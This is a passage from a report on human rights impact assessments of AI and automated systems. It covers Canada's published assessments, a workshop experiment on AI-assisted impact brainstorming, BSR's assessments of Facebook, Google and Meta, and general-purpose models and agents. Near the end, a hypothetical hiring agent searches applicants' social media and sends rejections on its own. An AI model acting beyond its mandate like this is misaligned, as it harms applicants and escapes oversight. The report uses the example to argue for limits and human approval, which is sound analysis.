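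The published assessments cannot establish this either, because they don't show how many automated systems a department has. A department that has published six assessments could have six systems or sixty. A register of every system that falls under the rule, including those without an assessment, would give the total.

The Treasury Board of Canada's draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication, peer review and periodic review among the scheme's challenges. The timing of publication matters most to people outside government, because a lawyer who reads an assessment a year after launch can use it in a client's case but has lost the chance to object before the system affected anyone.

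Publishing the assessments has had at least one practical benefit, greater transparency. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, relies on them as his main public source of information about the immigration department's automated systems, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Without them, a lawyer might not know that software had played a part in a client's application. To find out whether this transparency changes results, a researcher would have to examine cases in which lawyers used an assessment and see whether it helped them challenge a decision.

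Researchers could also use the collection to learn more about whether assessments find problems, by comparing successive versions of the same assessment. Departments must now review and update their published assessments on a schedule as well as after changes, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. If a department reported no risk of bias in 2022 and a new safeguard against bias in 2025, researchers could ask what it had discovered in between. If the answers never changed over several years of use, either the first assessment was very good or nobody had looked again.

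### Experiments on finding impacts

Trials in real organisations rarely have a comparison group, so it is hard to know what a team would have found without the tool. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) set up such a comparison in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in total, and only half of the teams had help from an AI tool.

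Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered software for allocating donated kidneys. Most used one of two structured methods. In a *Futures Wheel*, participants write a system's direct consequences around it, then the consequences of those, and so on for three rings. In *empathy mapping*, they imagine what a particular person affected by the system would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams started from a blank page instead. The structured methods did clearly better, so the researchers used only those for the kidney system.

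This is some of the best evidence that any method helps. It supports working through prepared questions or consequences, whether or not the team also uses AI.

An early version of the AI tool, tested in separate workshops, offered ideas unprompted, which participants found intrusive and even patronising. The final version responded only when asked, and could give a hint, suggest an impact, group similar notes or show reports of harm from comparable systems.

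The AI-assisted teams produced more of everything, but not equally.

| What the teams listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI help led to 48% more impacts for the chatbot, which matches the totals. They report 22% more for the kidney system, but that figure matches the benefits alone. The totals for that system differ by 41%.

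The headline figures overstate how much AI tools help with a human rights assessment, whose main purpose is to find harm. AI-assisted teams listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system, but more than twice as many benefits for the chatbot. A team that later weighs benefits against risks could therefore judge a system more favourably merely because an AI tool had helped it think of benefits.

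In the chatbot workshops, quality improved as well as quantity. Raters with a background in law or AI engineering gave the AI-assisted teams' risks an average severity of 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for the other teams' risks, and found them more plausible. For the kidney system, neither severity nor plausibility differed reliably, although the AI-assisted teams' risks were somewhat more specific to that system and their safeguards looked more effective. The researchers had not selected the raters for medical knowledge, so the raters may have missed differences that a transplant doctor or a patient would notice.

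Teams' own ideas were more often about long-term effects and wider systems, while the AI's were mostly about what the model might get wrong. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. It is probably best for a team to finish its own list first and then use the tool to check for gaps. One participant noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, and an agency working to a deadline would face the same risk.

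After the chatbot workshops, people in AI-assisted teams felt less anxious and more confident. They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend, at 2.74 out of 5 compared with 1.97 in the other teams. This is surprising because their teams had listed more risks, and raters had judged those risks more severe. Perhaps the participants felt reassured because they had also found more safeguards. But safeguards protect people only once they are implemented, and an assessment that makes the people doing it comfortable too early could do harm.

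The experiment had only ten workshops, with one team for each combination of system, method and AI support, so one unusually well-informed participant could have shifted a result. The raters judged whether an imagined risk was plausible, but nobody could check whether it would occur.

A better test of whether a tool helps teams find real problems would use a system with a known flaw. Researchers could give the file on an old scoring rule to teams using HUDERIA, the Dutch tool or no tool, without revealing what happened, and count how many asked for the figures that exposed the discrimination. Teams that listed many problems but missed the discrimination would score poorly.

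A trial of these tools would also need to include reluctant participants. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how to engage practitioners who are not already champions of responsible AI (RAI), notes that motivated people are more likely to volunteer for evaluations of such tools. Earlier studies had not controlled for this. The Dutch trials had the same problem at the level of organisations. Once assessment becomes compulsory, people who would never have volunteered will complete many of the forms, and their results could be much worse.

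### Measuring the effect on people

None of these studies compares people subject to assessed systems with those subject to unassessed ones. Individual cases cannot show what effect an assessment has either. Rotterdam might have rejected its fraud detection system even without an assessment, and DUO's rule might have passed a careless one.

A fair comparison is possible in principle. Suppose twenty employment agencies buy the same filter for job applications. Researchers could randomly assign ten to complete only the official template, and the other ten to complete it and also interview applicants, test the filter on old applications and publish their findings. After December 2027, the law will not allow a comparison group of public agencies that do no assessment, but this design would still show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

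The researchers could then estimate from a sample of rejections how many qualified people each agency had turned away, and compare the gap in rejection rates between disabled and other applicants across the groups. If each agency received 10,000 applications a year, each group of ten agencies would have about 6,000 disabled applicants in six months. Chance alone would shift the comparison by only about two percentage points. The uncertainty would be larger in practice because agencies differ in their jobs and applicants, but a fall in the gap from 17 points to four would still be easy to detect.

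The study would have to follow every applicant, including those at agencies that dropped the filter. If researchers looked only at filters still in use, the results would miss any assessment that persuaded an agency to abandon a bad one. Researchers would also need to know how staff at those agencies treated applicants, because dropping the filter helps disabled applicants only if staff unfairly reject fewer of them than the filter did.

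## How technology companies have assessed their own products

Technology companies began publishing human rights assessments of their products years before the AI Act, so outsiders can compare the assessors' recommendations with what the companies later did. These assessments cover much more than a deployer's assessment does. The employment agency has to examine one use of one filter on about 10,000 applicants a year. Facebook had more than two billion users in 2018, and they used it for purposes the company had not chosen, sometimes in countries it knew little about.

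### Cause, contribution and linkage

What a company should do about a harm depends partly on how the company is involved. The UN Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a report on Facebook in Myanmar by the non-profit advisory organisation Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), explains what each kind of involvement requires. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

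| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A software company uses its own filter to reject disabled job applicants unlawfully | Stop or prevent the harm |
| Contributes to it | The company trains the filter on biased records and sells it to an agency, which rejects disabled applicants | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
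| Is linked to it | An employer keeps an illegal blacklist of trade unionists in the company's ordinary spreadsheet program | Decide according to its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how crucial the relationship is, and whether ending it would harm people's rights |

Whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it matters a great deal to victims, because under the Principles a company should help to remedy harms it contributed to but need not itself provide a remedy for those it is only linked to.

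*Leverage* is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing harm. It varies even within one company. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations connected with Myanmar's military, but it had much less leverage over WhatsApp users, because encryption hides what they write. Similarly, a supplier can cut off an employment agency that breaks its contract, but has little leverage over someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

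### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018, Facebook commissioned BSR to assess its presence in Myanmar. About 20 million people there used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet, but the company had no staff in the country. During the assessment, UN investigators reported serious crimes under international law in Myanmar and described how people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Local organisations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. The Principles call for an assessment before an activity starts, so this one was at least six years late.

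BSR staff visited Myanmar twice between May and September, once to join discussions that Facebook ran and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including activists, charities, officials and businesses, and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work and commented on it, but BSR kept editorial control.

BSR's consultation in Myanmar probably affected which risks it prioritized. Most of the people it met there feared violence more than the deletion of legitimate posts, which a team at headquarters might have worried about most. BSR rated the consequences of hate speech as severe and those of mistaken deletions as less severe. Local groups also resented having to report dangerous posts themselves, and one interviewee said, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us."

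BSR concluded that Facebook contributed to violations of free expression when it removed posts by mistake, but was only "directly linked" to hate speech, because users posted it in breach of Facebook's rules. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) wrongly criticises BSR for not considering linkage at all. A better objection is that Facebook's own software ranked the posts people saw, so Facebook might have contributed to the harm if the software spread hateful posts further. Such a contribution is hard to rule out before doing the research BSR recommended into how hate speech spread in Myanmar.

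Opinio Juris's better-supported objection is that the assessment concentrated on future risks and gave little attention to Facebook's part in past atrocities. BSR acknowledged that many of the harms had already happened but used this mainly to judge how likely they were to happen again.

*An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook's response to BSR's assessment, accepted that the company had not done enough. By November 2018, Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, one short of its target for the year. It had set that target before BSR finished, so little of the credit for the hiring belongs to the assessment.

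In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. It found 63% of these before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. This is an improvement, but the percentage covers only posts that Facebook caught, so a company that missed most hate speech could still report a high figure. Warofka also writes that BSR acknowledged Facebook was "now taking the right corrective actions", though BSR had stated that judging how well Facebook carried out its policies was outside the scope of its work.

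Some recommendations later led to visible action. BSR had urged Facebook to preserve removed content as evidence and give it to international investigators. In August 2020, Facebook announced that it had begun to provide such data to the UN. The company also adopted the separate human rights policy BSR had recommended.

### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Google used an assessment at a much earlier stage. In 2018 it decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked out how to prevent abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges*. It then developed a narrower product for media companies to find celebrities in their videos by comparing faces with a database of licensed images. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee explain in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that Google commissioned the assessment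 from BSR while the tool was still in development.

BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) reports that BSR worked directly with the product team and that Google built BSR's recommendations into the tool. Google Cloud describes one safeguard as a predefined list of celebrities, such as actors and athletes, who meet set criteria. A customer should therefore be unable to use the tool to identify a protester in a crowd. In HUDERIA's terms, this *avoids* a harm, which is usually much easier to do before launch than after customers rely on a feature.

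Google published a summary of the assessment, so outsiders can check less of it than of the Myanmar assessment, which was published in full. Google has also changed its AI principles, which once ruled out certain technologies that violated human rights norms. The revised version promises due diligence to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this change a significant erosion. The criticism is fair, because a company can carry out due diligence and still go ahead with a technology that the earlier principles would have ruled out.

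### Meta in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, during two weeks of violence in Israel and Palestine, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had created to review its content decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, commissioned BSR to conduct the study (Meta, 2022). To start quickly, the company chose a rapid form of due diligence over a full human rights impact assessment.

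BSR assessed Meta from September 2021 to April 2022 by interviewing staff and affected people and examining internal data and individual cases. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers. Meta also missed more violations in Hebrew because it had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta lifted the penalties of users who successfully appealed, but those who never appealed kept theirs.

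One mistake shows why BSR needed access to Meta's records. An outsourced worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and the block hid it from search results. Outsiders could see that the hashtag had disappeared but could easily have mistaken the error for deliberate censorship.

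BSR found no intentional bias but "various instances of unintentional bias", according to Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta initially agreed to carry out ten and parts of four others, and to study six more. Lawfare reports that Meta rejected a proposal to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should affect platforms' policies, and said it would rely on its own lawyers.

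In its final update, Meta (2025) reports that it "fully implemented" 16 recommendations, was still working on one and would do nothing more about four. The 16 include four that Meta says it was already following before the study, so at most 12 are new work. Meta also defines "complete" to include partial implementation. For example, BSR recommended more staff and resources for the channels through which civil society groups report urgent problems. Meta clarified what the channels were for, improved the reporting tools and marked the recommendation complete.

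The most useful change was probably a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. Meta launched it in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis. Meta's update includes no figures showing that mistakes fell as a result.

Meta also dropped a recommendation to track hate speech by targeted group, citing limited resources. BSR had been unable to tell whether antisemitic content increased in May 2021 because Meta did not count it separately. Assessors who study the next crisis may be unable to make such comparisons for the same reason.

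### Does it matter who pays?

A company that commissions an assessment pays the assessor, chooses the subject and can influence what the public sees. BSR carried out all three of these assessments and works with many large companies, so it has an interest in keeping their trust.

Meta paid BSR for its assessment, but BSR still reached conclusions that embarrassed the company. Access Now, a digital rights group that had long accused Meta of bias, responded, "Now we have the receipts to prove it." However, the public can judge only the assessments that companies publish, which may be more favourable or more candid than those they withhold.

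A bigger problem is that companies choose what to assess. BSR's study of Meta covered one month and left out the company's wider role in Israel and Palestine. Google assessed a specialised tool for media companies before launch, but shareholders have had to press its parent company, Alphabet, to assess targeted advertising, a far larger business. Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks* describes a shareholder group's proposal for such an assessment, its third annual proposal in a row. The group is campaigning for the proposal, but it is right that the choice of product can matter more than the quality of the assessment.

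Companies also control the evidence that assessors use. For the Myanmar assessment, BSR relied partly on information from Facebook and did not audit it. In the later study, BSR could check its conclusions against Meta's internal data, but the data was not reliable enough to publish in detail. Readers therefore know that Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate, but not how much higher.

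The best reply to these criticisms is that an assessor who works with a company can find the causes of a problem and change a product before release. An outside investigator without legal powers could have done little about the design of Google's tool. This is a reason to give assessors access, but a company can do that without choosing the question they investigate. The Oversight Board's role in the Meta study is a useful model, although a regulator would be more independent. Meta graded its own progress after the study, but the assessor should do this.

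### Models and agents without a single purpose

A general-purpose model raises a somewhat different difficulty from Google's narrow tool or Facebook's social network, because the same model can draft a job advertisement and rank the applicants. It is hard to find a published human rights assessment of such a model that is comparable to BSR's work on Myanmar.

Most assessment methods start from an intended purpose. Without one, a team cannot say who might be harmed, how badly or how often. The deployer can supply the purpose. The Dutch tool advises assessing concrete uses, which works well for an employment agency that wants a model to summarise CVs. But no single deployer can see the total harm. If the model leaves a vital qualification out of 1% of summaries, an agency with 10,000 applicants might record 100 people affected, while the same fault across 500 similar agencies would affect 50,000.

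The developer of a general-purpose system needs to assess faults likely to appear across many uses, and each deployer needs to assess its own use. The AI Act partly follows this division. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights. Under Article 25, a deployer that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system. An agency that does this with an ordinary chatbot could take on duties to test and document a system it knows little about.

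AI agents make it harder to decide what an assessment should cover, because they choose their own steps. An agent told to fill 40 vacancies might search applicants' social media, rank them by what it finds and send the rejections. An assessor who examined the search tool, the language model and the email program separately could miss the hiring decisions they produce together.

The agency can partly address this by limiting what the agent may do, as Google limited facial recognition to a list of celebrities. It could block access to social media, require a person to approve each rejection and keep a log of every step. The assessment would then cover the permitted actions and what happens when the agent combines them. This works less well for a developer whose customers set the permissions. The developer could instead choose a few high-risk settings, such as recruitment or policing, and assess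 each one in depth, as Facebook did with a high-risk country.

The OECD describes HUDERIA as technology-neutral, so a team can apply it to a general-purpose model or an agent. The team still has to decide which uses to examine.

### The Council of Europe's work with companies

The Council of Europe intends HUDERIA for companies as well as public bodies, and its February 2026 expert meeting discussed what companies need from the method. At a committee meeting in April, members stressed that the method should be practical for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Making it practical for them will be difficult, since a firm with 20 employees cannot send staff abroad twice to interview 60 people.

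The Council of Europe already had a partnership with technology companies including Facebook, Google and Microsoft when it signed a separate agreement with Microsoft in October 2026. Council of Europe (2026) describes the agreement as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That aim is very general, and the signing alone is not evidence that Microsoft will assess its products with HUDERIA.

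Two other projects could affect suppliers more directly. In the same month, the Council of Europe's digital technologies committee, the CDNET, adopted guidance on roles and responsibilities in AI projects, which could help developers and deployers agree on who assesses what. The committee is also preparing procurement guidelines, which could give public agencies more leverage over developers if many agencies ask for the same evidence.
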